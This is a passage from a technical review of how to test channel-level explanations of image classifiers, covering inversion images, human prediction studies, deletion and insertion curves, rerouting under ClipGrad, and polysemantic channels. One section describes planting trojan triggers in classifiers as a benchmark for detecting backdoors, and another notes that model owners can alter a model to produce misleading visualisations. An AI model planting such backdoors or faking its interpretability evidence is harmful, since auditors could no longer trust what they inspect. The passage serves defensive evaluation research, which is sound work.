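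### What the channel ablations add

To connect the images with predictions, Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their image energy fell on the tail. Shu then zeroed the channels in that order for every test photograph of a Birman and recorded the average probability of the correct class.

| Channels removed | Most tail energy first | Random order | Least tail energy first |
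|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

The ranking from one photograph helped find channels that mattered for other photographs of the same breed. This is evidence that the differences between channel images are related to the prediction. But the test covers only one class and one marked region, and the evidence that the classifier uses these channels comes from the ablation. The test also doesn't show that the high-ranking channels detect tails, because they might encode another feature of the cat that puts energy in the same region. Hiding the tail and checking whether those channels still matter would help distinguish these explanations.

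If every deep channel encodes the whole scene, the most prominent object in one channel's image does not by itself reveal that channel's role. A dog in the image might also appear in the images of hundreds of other channels. One would have to find what distinguishes the channel from the others, and then test the channel's effect on the output.

The finding may not extend to all inversions. Adjoint inversion uses derivatives calculated at the photograph, so the scene may come partly from those derivatives instead of the channel. One could test this by inserting the channel's activations from another photograph while keeping the original derivatives. If the original scene still appeared, the channel would not be its source. Shu does not report this test.

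The spread of a channel's image also depends on how the inverter is trained. Shu measured this spread on a scale where 1 means the energy is distributed evenly over all the pixels. For birds, the standard method scored 0.894. The untrained version scored 0.869, although its reconstructions barely resembled the photographs. Adding a weak penalty on spread during training lowered the score to 0.739 and improved structural similarity from 37.8 to 47.2, so a good reconstruction doesn't require such diffuse channel images.

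The finding is a strong reason for caution about adjoint images, and a weaker one for images generated from noise using only the channel's activations. Neither kind of single-channel image shows whether the channel raises or lowers a logit.

### How the network processes the images

An optimised image can strongly activate a unit and still produce different activations from photographs in most of the earlier layers. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't trust your eyes*, using GoogLeNet's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class. They generated an image for each class unit, recorded the activations it produced at every layer, and calculated their rank correlation with the activations produced by photographs of the same class.

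The correlations were rescaled so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0. In those layers, an image optimised for "cat" resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an airplane did. The similarity rose only in the last third.

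Some difference in the early layers is harmless, since an image can show a cat's face without natural colours or textures. But the mismatch also appeared in layers thought to detect parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should activate similar channels to a photograph of one. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes natural input. The experiment supports this for one method and one network. Testing the last layer is a strength because the correct meaning of each unit is known, but the experiment doesn't show how images for middle layers such as inception4d would do.

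The search compares the inverted image with the source photograph only at the chosen layer. To check the result, one can run both images through the network and compare their activations at earlier layers. A large difference there would mean that the inverted image produces similar activations at the chosen layer from different ones earlier in the network, but a small difference would not guarantee that the image is trustworthy.

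VITAL, a 2025 method by Görgün and colleagues, partly answers this criticism by matching the distribution of activations in several layers to that of real photographs. Its images should therefore do better in those layers, though that is partly because the method is designed to produce this match. A similar distribution in each channel also doesn't guarantee that the same combinations of channels are active.

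Geirhos and colleagues also showed that people with access to a model can alter it to produce misleading visualisations, so these images are not enough on their own for an outside audit.

### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper examines whether a unit's visualisations would be enough to predict its activation f(x) on a new image x, assuming the search works perfectly. In that case, activation maximisation gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values.

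Suppose a channel's activation depends only on the number of stripes in an image, from 0 with no stripes to 1 with ten. It might rise evenly with each stripe, stay below 0.1 until the tenth, or jump above 0.9 at the first. In all three cases, the same images produce the lowest and highest activations, but an image with five stripes produces an activation of 0.5 in the first case, below 0.1 in the second and above 0.9 in the third.

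Guessing that f(x) is halfway between its minimum and maximum gives an error of at most half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method of predicting f(x) from the visualisations can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, even if one knows that the network was trained in the ordinary way or that its function is piecewise linear. No such method can guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum, either.

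The guarantee requires knowing much more about f. If f is constant, or a linear function of a single number, the two extremes determine it completely. If we know that f changes slowly enough as the image changes, we can at least tell whether a new value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that predictions from visualisations usually fail. They also concern activation maximisation, not inversion. But inversion, which matches a photograph's activations, gives even less information about a channel's range because it compares two images at only one level of activation. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset examples.

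### What people can predict from the images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well the images work in practice by asking ten participants to predict the activations of GoogLeNet channels. In each trial, participants looked at reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

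Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised reference images. With photographs as references, they chose correctly in 92% and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance. The optimised images were therefore useful, but less so than photographs, which anyone can find by running a dataset through the network.

In a second experiment with 23 participants, experts and lay people did not differ significantly. With a single reference image, accuracy was about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating references, accuracy was 72% for optimised images and 91% for photographs. Borowski and colleagues also found only a small, non-significant difference between channels that researchers had picked as easy to interpret and randomly chosen ones.

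Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images, which is a good answer for a classifier of photographs. However, the test used extreme activations, and a photograph can help someone pick the right answer through features that merely accompany what the channel detects.

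Optimised images should have an advantage when the task is to separate these features. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), with 323 online participants and two experts. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

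| Information available | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Other references, including photographs | 66% to 67% |
| No reference images | 60% |
| Simple rule: choose the copy that leaves the main object visible | 63% |

The optimised images gave no measurable advantage over photographs, and only a small one over having no reference images. The two experts, who had designed the experiment, did only 1% to 6% better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The square patches had a fixed size and may often have covered several features at once, which limits how precisely the task could test people's understanding.

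The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues reused the earlier task of choosing between two photographs, testing 767 units in nine networks with over 1,900 participants. Participants chose correctly about 80% of the time when given example photographs, which helped more than optimised images for every network. Optimised images helped much more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less than photographs. Participants did worse on the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, so better classification had not made single units easier to understand.

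VITAL's images might better help people predict a channel's activation, since participants in Görgün and colleagues' study preferred them to those of older methods. But those participants rated how well an image matched a class name or a real image patch, which is a different task. The 2020, 2021 and 2023 studies used activation maximisation, so they don't measure how much people learn from comparing the inversions of a full and a masked tensor. An equivalent test would show participants both inversions, ask which part of the photograph the kept channels depend on, and check the answers by covering that part.

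## Testing whether the identified channels are the ones the model uses

People may agree that a channel's image shows a muzzle, and even predict the channel's activations correctly, even if the classifier doesn't use that channel. An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns against confusing the two, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

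Suppose a classifier recognises Leonbergs mainly by the grass around them. An explanation that selects muzzle channels would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that selects grass channels would be faithful, even though it exposes a flaw in the classifier. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) makes the same point about tumours in brain scans. Better overlap between a heatmap and the tumour supports a claim about localisation, but doesn't establish that the model relies on the tumour more.

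Faithfulness has no single measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the general definition leaves open which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An experimenter therefore has to choose a test that fits the claim. For example, showing that certain channels are enough for a prediction requires a different test from showing that the prediction fails without them.

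### Deletion and insertion curves

For a ranked list of channels, the usual tests are deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the intact layer and ablates the channels one after another, beginning with the highest-ranked. Insertion starts from a fully ablated layer and restores them in the same order. Let D(i) be the class score after i channels have gone, and I(i) the score with only the top i channels intact. For a layer of K channels, the areas under the two curves are

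deletion area = (D(1) + D(2) + … + D(K)) / K

insertion area = (I(1) + I(2) + … + I(K)) / K

A good ranking has a low deletion area, because the score falls early, and a high insertion area, because the score recovers early. In the toy classifier, with zeros as replacement values and the zebra logit as the score, three orders give these results:

| Order | Logit during deletion | Deletion area | Logit during insertion | Insertion area |
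|---|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2, c3, c4 | 3, −1, −2, 0 | 0 | 4, 4, 5, 3 | 4 |
| c1, c3, c2, c4 | 3, 2, −2, 0 | 0.75 | 4, 5, 5, 3 | 4.25 |
| c3, c1, c2, c4 | 2, 2, −2, 0 | 0.5 | 1, 5, 5, 3 | 3.5 |

The first order follows the Shapley values and the last follows the leave-one-out scores. The first order scores best on deletion because it removes both duplicates at once. The second scores best on insertion because it restores c3 before the second duplicate. Both are valid, since deletion and insertion test different things about the same four channels.

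Some papers define deletion differently. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) gives a formula that removes the lowest-ranked features first. Deletion then passes through the same sets of features as insertion, in reverse order, so the two curves contain the same information if both use the same replacement value. But researchers who test pixels often use black for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion, which makes the curves differ.

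A single ranking of channels can also be the wrong form of explanation. Møller and colleagues show that one ranking gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one. Extremal channel masks come from a separate search at each size, so their sets need not be nested. A mask also doesn't rank the channels it keeps.

For an unranked set, one can use two measures that Shanklin and colleagues describe for words in a text. Sufficiency is the original score minus the score with only the chosen set intact, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the original score minus the score with the chosen set removed, so higher is better. For a set S of channels:

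sufficiency = s(all) − s(only S)

comprehensiveness = s(all) − s(all except S)

A good result on either measure supports only a claim about this score, these images and this replacement value. The area also doesn't show the shape of the curve. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) compared several pixel rankings, including one from Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients between a baseline and the image. Integrated Gradients produced by far the steepest fall at first, but its curve then flattened. The review links this to adversarial examples, in which small, unnatural changes mislead the network. A steep fall may therefore mean that the top-ranked pixels are ones whose replacement misleads the network, rather than the evidence it normally uses.

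The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that different faithfulness measures often rank pixel methods differently, and that a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM could outscore leading methods on existing measures. A high score on one measure is therefore not enough to show that a method is faithful to the model.

### Random channels as a control

If ablating ten chosen channels lowers a logit by 3, ablating any other ten might lower it as much. The control is to ablate many random sets of ten from the same layer, on the same images and with the same replacement value. If the chosen set lowers the logit more than each of 999 random sets does, chance is a poor explanation, because a randomly chosen set would rank first among the thousand only once in a thousand times.

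Passing this test shows that the chosen channels matter more than a typical set of that size, which may be easy to achieve if most channels are barely active. A stricter control compares them only with channels of similar activity. Another control tests the ranking within the selection. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) did this for pixels by selecting a group with an attribution method and masking random members of it. With channels, one could ablate ten random members of the top 50 and compare the effect with that of ablating the top ten. If the effect is the same, the method has found a useful group, but its ranking within the group means little.

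It also helps to know the best possible result. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing pixel tests with a random order and with the best-scoring order found by brute-force search. Searching all orders of inception4d's 528 channels is impossible, but a greedy search would give a high standard for comparison.

Comparing methods requires using the same layer and the same units. *FaCT* (2025) sets this condition for comparing concept rankings, where a concept is a pattern over many channels. If one method divides the layer into 20 concepts and another into 8,000, each deletion step removes a different share of the layer, so the deletion curves depend on the division as well as the ranking.

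### Randomising the weights

A method that ignores what the network has learned can't explain its predictions. To detect such methods, researchers compare the explanation for a trained network with the explanation for a copy with random weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes this test, in which the weights can be replaced or shuffled one layer at a time. The cascading version starts at the output and works back towards the image, producing a new explanation after each layer. Correlation or structural similarity measures how much the explanation has changed. A related test compares the original network's explanations with those of a second network trained on shuffled labels.

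Some popular methods fail the test of replacing the network's weights with random ones. In examples from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), guided backpropagation, which modifies the backward pass, produces a similar heatmap even when the whole network has random weights. The heatmap shows the outlines of the bird in the photograph and little about the classifier. *CRAFT* (2022), which finds concepts in a layer's activations, passed the test. With random weights, its concepts reflected mainly the distribution of colours and looked very different from those of the trained network. The heatmaps from *SUNY* (2023), which includes explanations based on filters, also changed markedly for a VGG16, though the published check shows only one image.

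For a channel ranking, the most informative version of the randomisation test randomises only the layers after the one under study. Channel 466 then keeps the same activations, so any change in its rank must come from the later layers. A ranking by activation alone would not change, so it would fail the test. Inversions of the full activation tensor would not change either, but they are not meant to show which channels the model uses.

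Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a ranking can depend on the weights and still describe their effect incorrectly. A ranking from real ablations will almost certainly pass, since each ablation runs the altered layers.

### When the test repeats the search

Suppose an experimenter picks the ten channels whose zeroing lowers the zebra logit most, then reports that zeroing them lowers the zebra logit. The experiment measures that claim directly. The test becomes circular if the experimenter also uses the result to show that this ranking is better than another, or that it has identified the evidence the classifier normally uses. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) describes the general problem that such evaluations mainly measure how similar the explanation method is to the test.

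The search for an extremal channel mask maximises the class logit while replacing the other channels with zeros, so measuring sufficiency with zeros and the same logit shows only that the search worked. A similar problem arises near the end of a network. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves that several importance scores give optimal deletion and insertion curves in the penultimate layer. When each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's features, the weights and activations determine the best order, so a perfect curve shows only that the order was calculated correctly.

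One remedy is to test the channels on images that were not used to select them. Each channel's measured effect is partly noise, so the ten largest effects out of 528 will tend to be overestimates. New images remove this bias, as in Bau and colleagues' ski-resort experiment. A mask for a single photograph has no held-out images in this sense, but one can still test it on a slightly different crop, or on other photographs of the class if the claim is about the class.

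If the channels were chosen using zeros as the replacement value, repeating the test with means or values from other images can show whether the result depends on zeros. *MambaLIFT* (2026) makes a similar check for pixels. It fixed the mean colour as the main replacement in advance, tested on 1,000 held-out images, and repeated the test with blurred pixels while leaving the heatmaps unchanged. Fixing the settings in advance is important because faithfulness measures have at least three free settings that a researcher can use to manipulate the outcome, as *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) shows.

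The last remedy is to measure a different output. If channels were chosen for their effect on a logit, we can test their effect on the margin over a competing class. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this margin for concepts, for example between "beagle" and "foxhound". Across 202 pairs of classes, deleting concepts in the order it ranks them moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting them in random order did. The choice of output can reverse a conclusion. For example, c4 lowers the zebra logit but increases zebra's lead over horse.

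### How the design changes the result

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much such choices matter on a classifier that uses a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. For each of 116 test scans, they ranked patches with several heatmap methods, removed the patches in steps of 5%, and recorded the model's confidence. Three of their four removal methods filled the patches with a fixed intensity. The fourth, attention masking, blocked them inside the transformer so they could not affect the result. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

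| Order of patches | Black | Lowest intensity in the scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, random removal did nearly as much damage as the best methods and slightly more than HiResCAM. The "black" value was far outside the range of values in the test scans, so most of the damage probably occurred because the patches were so unusual. With attention masking, the best methods were clearly better than random.

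Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods changed. The evidence for this is weak for the top two, because Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-CAM swapped places by margins much smaller than their confidence intervals. The stronger result is that a bad replacement value can hide the difference between an informative ranking and a random one. In the black column, this problem is visible only by comparison with the random row.

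Averaging each class-specific heatmap over the three classes raised Grad-CAM's deletion area under attention masking from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random score. Part of the Grad-CAM heatmap's advantage therefore came from being computed for the class that the test measured. Likewise, a channel ranking for one logit will have an advantage over a ranking for overall accuracy if the test measures that logit.

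The classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. The comparison is still valid, because an explanation can be faithful to a poor model, but the methods might rank differently on a better one.

### The same output by another route

Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM optimises the insertion score directly by training a separate network to produce pixel rankings with a large insertion area. They report that it also does well on other measures and passes weight randomisation. These checks don't show whether the partly restored image raises the class score through the same channels as the original photograph.

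Zhang and McMillan designed a test for this. Their worry is rerouting, in which an altered image reaches the same output through channels that didn't support the original prediction. To provoke it, they built an optimiser that searches for pixel masks at five sizes. Each smaller mask lies inside the next larger one, and each mask maximises the class logit. Averaging the masks gives a ranking of the pixels. They then compared this ranking with those of standard methods as follows:

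1. Run the original photograph and record the probability of its top class.
2. In the last block of channels, zero the channel whose loss lowers this probability most. Leave it at zero, find the next one, and continue until the probability is half its original value or less.
3. Restore the photograph's pixels in the order of the ranking, starting from a blank image, and average the class probability over the steps. This is the ordinary insertion score.
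4. Repeat the insertion with the selected channels held at zero.
5. Divide the second score by the first.

ratio ρ = insertion score with the channels zeroed / ordinary insertion score

The test selects the channels from the original photograph alone, before any pixels are ranked, and uses the same set for every ranking. A low ratio means the restored pixels depend on those channels, and a ratio near 1 means they hardly do. The table gives averages over 3,000 ImageNet images.

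| Pixel ranking | VGG16: insertion | VGG16: ratio | ResNet50: insertion | ResNet50: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| Extremal perturbation (2019 pixel masks) | 0.473 | 0.368 | 0.516 | 0.408 |
| Unconstrained optimiser | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| Optimiser with value filter | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| Optimiser with inactive-unit filter | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.626 | 0.458 |

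The unconstrained optimiser has by far the best insertion scores. But zeroing a set of channels that halves the original photograph's probability when removed lowers the optimiser's score by only about a fifth. Zeroing removes everything those channels contribute, so most of the optimiser's score must come through other channels. Zeroing random sets of the same size gave ratios of about 0.995 for VGG16, so zeroing just any set of that size would not lower the standard methods' scores as much. Zhang and McMillan did not report this control for ResNet50.

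A second test started from a black image instead of a photograph. The optimiser targeted each of the other 999 classes in turn and succeeded for 94.7% of them with VGG16 and 97.1% with ResNet50. The mask could blend the black with another uniform colour, which was evidently enough to create patterns that the networks assigned to almost any class.

The activations also moved away from their original values. In VGG16's last block, their cosine similarity to the original photograph's activations was 0.344 for the unconstrained optimiser and 0.640 for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. This measure isn't enough by itself, because Integrated Gradients had an even lower similarity, 0.260, but a ratio of only 0.357, so its images' scores, though low, still depended on the selected channels.

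The ordinary deletion test would also have cast doubt on the unconstrained optimiser. On VGG16, its deletion area was 0.185, against 0.102 for Grad-CAM, so removing its top pixels first damaged the prediction less. Because the optimiser was best at insertion but among the worst at deletion, it had probably fitted the insertion test rather than found the pixels the classifier relies on.

### What the gradient filter changes

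Zhang and McMillan's remedy, ClipGrad, filters the gradients that guide the search without changing the network or its forward pass. At each hidden unit, it compares the current activation with its value on the original photograph. If the gradient would push the activation further from that value, ClipGrad sets the gradient to zero.

Suppose a unit had an activation of 2 on the photograph and has reached 2.5 during the search. The value filter blocks a gradient that would raise it to 2.6 but allows one that would lower it to 2.4. The looser inactive-unit filter blocks increases only in units that were inactive on the photograph, so it would allow the increase to 2.6.

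Both filters lowered the ratio to the range of the standard methods and cut the success rate on black images to about 0.1%. They also removed much of the gain in insertion, although both still scored higher than Grad-CAM. The drop from 0.729 to 0.512 on VGG16 suggests that much of the optimiser's original lead came from rerouting. The value filter's high activation similarity is weaker evidence, because the filter enforces that similarity directly. The ratio is a better test of the filter, since the search never used the selected channels.

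A third filter blocks only decreases below the original activation. On VGG16 its ratio was 0.424, almost the same as the inactive-unit filter's, but it still produced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of cases, so the ratio isn't enough on its own.

### Limits of the ratio

Zhang and McMillan present the ratio only as a way to rank methods, and set no threshold above which an explanation is unfaithful. The ratio also depends on the block, the replacement value and the stopping point. They varied the block and the stopping point on VGG16, using three layers and stopping when the probability reached 25%, 50% or 75% of its original value. The unconstrained optimiser's ratios ranged from 0.726 to 0.916, and were well above those of every other method in all nine settings.

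Redundancy is a further limit, which Zhang and McMillan don't discuss. A greedy search can miss duplicate channels, such as c1 and c2 in the toy classifier. If ablating another channel halves the probability, the search stops with neither duplicate in the set. An image that works entirely through c1 and c2 will then have a high ratio and look rerouted, although both channels supported the original prediction.

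This is less likely in ResNet50's last block, where each logit is a sum over channels, so a duplicate can't hide the loss of another channel's contribution. VGG16 has further non-linear layers after the block. In both networks, though, stopping at half leaves out channels that supply the remaining probability. The stricter 25% setting partly addresses this by adding channels to the set, and in VGG16's last block the optimiser still had a ratio of 0.726, compared with 0.246 for Grad-CAM.

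The test also works less well outside convolutional networks. For DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, Zhang and McMillan masked image patches instead of channels. The unconstrained optimiser's ratio was 0.453, slightly below the ratios for two standard methods, AttnLRP and SLOC. The activations were a clearer sign of rerouting, because the optimiser moved them further from their original values than either method did. The optimiser also produced the requested class from a black image in 99.5% of cases without the value filter and 0.1% with it.

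### Could optimised channel masks reroute?

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) provide the closest published evidence in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*. They studied methods that search for a small group of neurons, spread over all layers, that preserves a network's response when all other neurons are set to zero. Like an extremal channel mask, such a group is found by requiring the same output from fewer parts of the network.

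Khakzar and colleagues showed that this requirement doesn't guarantee a relevant group of neurons. A neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing to the response, but removing other neurons can activate it. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(a − b) with a = 2 and b = 3 outputs zero, and removing b raises its output to 2. To demonstrate the problem, they built a search that repeatedly removed the least important neuron that was still active and kept the inactive ones. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 ImageNet images. When 10% of the neurons remained, about 69% of those had been inactive on the original image.

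The search was designed to fail, so the 69% only shows what the objective permits. Distillation guided routing, an existing method, gives a better idea of what usually happens. When its mask values all started at 1, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been silent. With random starting values, the neurons it selected differed much more from the originally active ones.

Khakzar and colleagues preferred to rank neurons by their contribution, measured for example as activation times gradient. This ranking gives every silent neuron a score of zero, so it was certain to get a perfect result on their count of silent neurons. As separate evidence, they optimised images to raise the response with all but the selected neurons switched off. With 2% of the neurons left, the groups chosen by contribution for a photograph of figs produced recognisable figs, while most groups chosen by other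 methods produced something like noise.

Whether the same failure affects GoogLeNet's extremal channel masks can only be inferred. These masks act on one layer and can only weaken its channels, so a channel of inception4d that is inactive on the photograph stays inactive. The mask therefore can't reroute the computation within that layer, but it could do so in the three modules that follow. Setting 503 of the 528 channels to zero might activate later units that those channels had suppressed, and these units might support the class.

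Optimising a logit doesn't always cause rerouting, since the 2019 pixel masks had ratios in the normal range in Zhang and McMillan's test. Those masks have to be smooth, though, and the channel masks don't, which may make rerouting more likely with channel masks. But a search over 528 channels has far less freedom than one over tens of thousands of pixels, which may make it less likely.

An experimenter could settle the question by adapting the same test. They would first find channels in GoogLeNet's last module whose removal halves the class probability for the intact photograph, then run the masked inception4d tensor with and without those channels. If removing them hardly changes the class score, the masked tensor probably affects the score through other channels. Counting later units that are active only under the mask would provide a second check.

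### Tests with a known answer

The difficulty with all these tests is that nobody knows the correct list of channels for a network trained on photographs. One solution is to plant a rule, called a trojan, by training a network to predict a chosen class when an image contains a chosen trigger, such as a patch or an unrelated object. An explanation method should then lead people to the trigger.

Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans of three types in an image classifier. They first tried 16 methods that highlight important parts of an image. These methods often failed to identify the trigger even when given images containing it, and real users usually don't have such images. They also tested seven methods that generate images from the network, as activation maximisation does, and measured whether the results helped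 people discover the trojans.

A competition in 2024 extended the benchmark to 16 trojans and kept four of them secret from the competitors. This makes the test harder to game, because competitors can't tune a method to produce an answer they don't know. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) discusses one entry, FEUD, which estimates the trigger from the network, generates a verbal description of it, and then uses a diffusion model to turn both into a clearer picture. The clearer picture may help people, but the diffusion model can add details that the trojan doesn't use, so the final image needs to be tested on the network.

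These benchmarks measure whether people or programs can recover the cue in the image. They don't score channel ablation or channel masks, so it is still largely unknown how reliably those methods find the channels behind a planted cue. In the nearest result, Shah and colleagues ablated 25 components of a ResNet-18 with a planted blue-square trigger, which undid much of the trigger's effect. This shows that their scores found channels the trigger depended on, though not necessarily all of them, and the method had the advantage of comparing images with and without the square.

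An experimenter who plants a cue knows which trigger the network learned, but not which channels carry it, because training determines that. A fair test of a channel method would therefore ablate the channels it selects. Adding the trigger should then no longer change the prediction, while accuracy on ordinary images should stay about the same. Ablating random sets of channels with similar activity should not have this effect. To test sufficiency, one would keep only the selected channels and check that the trigger still works and that images without it are not assigned to the planted class.

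Only a network with hand-set weights, like the toy classifier, comes with a known list of the channels it uses. Testing a method on such a network can reveal definite errors, such as missing both c1 and c2, but success on four channels is weak evidence that the method will work on 528.

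## When a single channel is the wrong unit

Ablation, Shapley values, channel masks and single-channel inversions all treat channels as the natural parts of a layer. The network might instead compute with combinations of channels, as the toy classifier does with its duplicates. We can describe c1 and c2 by half their sum, s = (c1 + c2) / 2, and half their difference, d = (c1 − c2) / 2. No information is lost, because c1 = s + d and c2 = s − d. On the zebra image, s is 1 and d is 0. Removing one channel at a time missed the classifier's reliance on this pair, but setting s to zero makes both channels zero, so the zebra logit falls from 3 to −1 and the prediction changes to horse.

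### One channel, several meanings

A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes one, channel 1660 in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. It responds strongly to parts of digital clocks and to cauliflower, and it contributes to the logits of both classes, so zeroing it would lower both logits.

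When Hesse and colleagues generated an image for this channel with MACO, it contained both cauliflower patterns and parts of clocks. For other polysemantic channels, the image may show only one of the meanings, which is worse because a viewer can't tell from the image that there is another. Inversion has a similar problem. If a mask keeps only channel 1660 for a photograph of a clock, the masked tensor shows where and how strongly the channel was active, but not what activated it, so the inverted image could contain cauliflower.

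If removing a channel lowers accuracy on several classes, that doesn't prove the channel is polysemantic, because the classes may share a visual feature. When Zhou and colleagues removed one channel from an AlexNet, accuracy fell on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. The channel responded to trade signs on a white background, and all three of these seemingly unrelated objects can carry lettering.

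To tell the two cases apart, Hesse and colleagues look at what activates the channel. They first find channels that contribute substantially to two classes. For each class, they then use activation times gradient to calculate how much every channel in the previous layer contributes to that channel. If the two sets of contributions have a cosine similarity below 0.5, different inputs activate the channel for the two classes, and they count it as polysemantic. Channel 1660 was just below the threshold, with a similarity of 0.47.

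### One meaning, many channels

The opposite problem is a concept that no single channel represents well. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) measured how common this is, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used over 60,000 images labelled for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials and colours. For 682 of the concepts, the labels mark the exact pixels.

One of their tests was to outline the concept in an image. For each channel k, they set a threshold Tₖ that its activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions. A single channel's outline consists of the places where it exceeds this threshold. To combine channels, they learned one weight per channel for each concept:

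M(x) = σ(sum over channels of wₖ × [Aₖ(x) > Tₖ])

Here Aₖ(x) is the map of channel k on image x, and the bracket is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the outline includes the places where this number is above one half. Training adjusts the weights to match the labelled pixels and leaves AlexNet unchanged. The score is the total area shared by the outline and the labelled region across all images of the concept, divided by the total area covered by either across the same images.

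A single channel is a combination in which every other channel has zero weight, so a learned combination should do at least as well as the best single channel on the images used to learn it. Fong and Vedaldi therefore scored both on other images. In the fifth convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts. In a second test, deciding whether a concept was present anywhere in the image, it did so for 88.1%. For some colours, combining channels improved the result up to fourfold. Most of the exceptions involved small objects or concepts with few training examples, so the cause may be poorly learned weights rather than a single channel that fully represents the concept.

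Fong and Vedaldi also varied the number of channels in a combination. Average performance at outlining a concept peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Detecting whether a concept was present stopped improving by about 50 channels for most categories, though scenes needed only about 15. Individual channels also served several concepts. One in the fifth layer was active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which suggests that it responds to a broader concept than any of the three labels.

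Like any probe, a learned combination of channels shows what information can be read from them, but not whether the classifier uses it. Still, the results undermine the inference that a channel is where the network represents dogs because it responds to dogs. Single channels remain informative, because for over 80% of concepts in the fifth layer, channels that did well alone also tended to get larger weights in the combination.

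### Rotating the channels

If concepts are spread over many channels, the channels may be no more meaningful than any other set of directions. A direction assigns a weight to each channel, and a single channel is the direction with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the rest. Fong and Vedaldi mention earlier work in which the image patches that most activated randomly chosen directions also looked coherent, so pictures alone can't show whether channels are more meaningful than other directions.

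Zhou and colleagues tested it by ablation. They multiplied a layer's activations by a random rotation, which gives the same number of new coordinates, each a mixture of all the channels. Undoing the rotation restores the original activations exactly, so the rotation alone has no effect on accuracy. They then set one new coordinate to zero, undid the rotation and ran the rest of the network. For a direction r of length 1, this replaces the activations a at each position with

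a′ = a − (r · a) × r

In the last convolutional stage of an AlexNet and a ResNet-18, removing channels did clearly more damage than removing random directions, measured by the drop in accuracy on the class that each removal hurt most. Removing channels also lowered overall accuracy more, but the difference was tiny.

This is good evidence that channels are privileged directions in these networks. The full set of random directions contains the same information as the full set of channels, so removing one of either kind would do similar damage if class information were spread evenly in every direction. A plausible reason for the difference is that the ReLU sets the negative values of each channel to zero separately, but doesn't do this to mixtures of channels.

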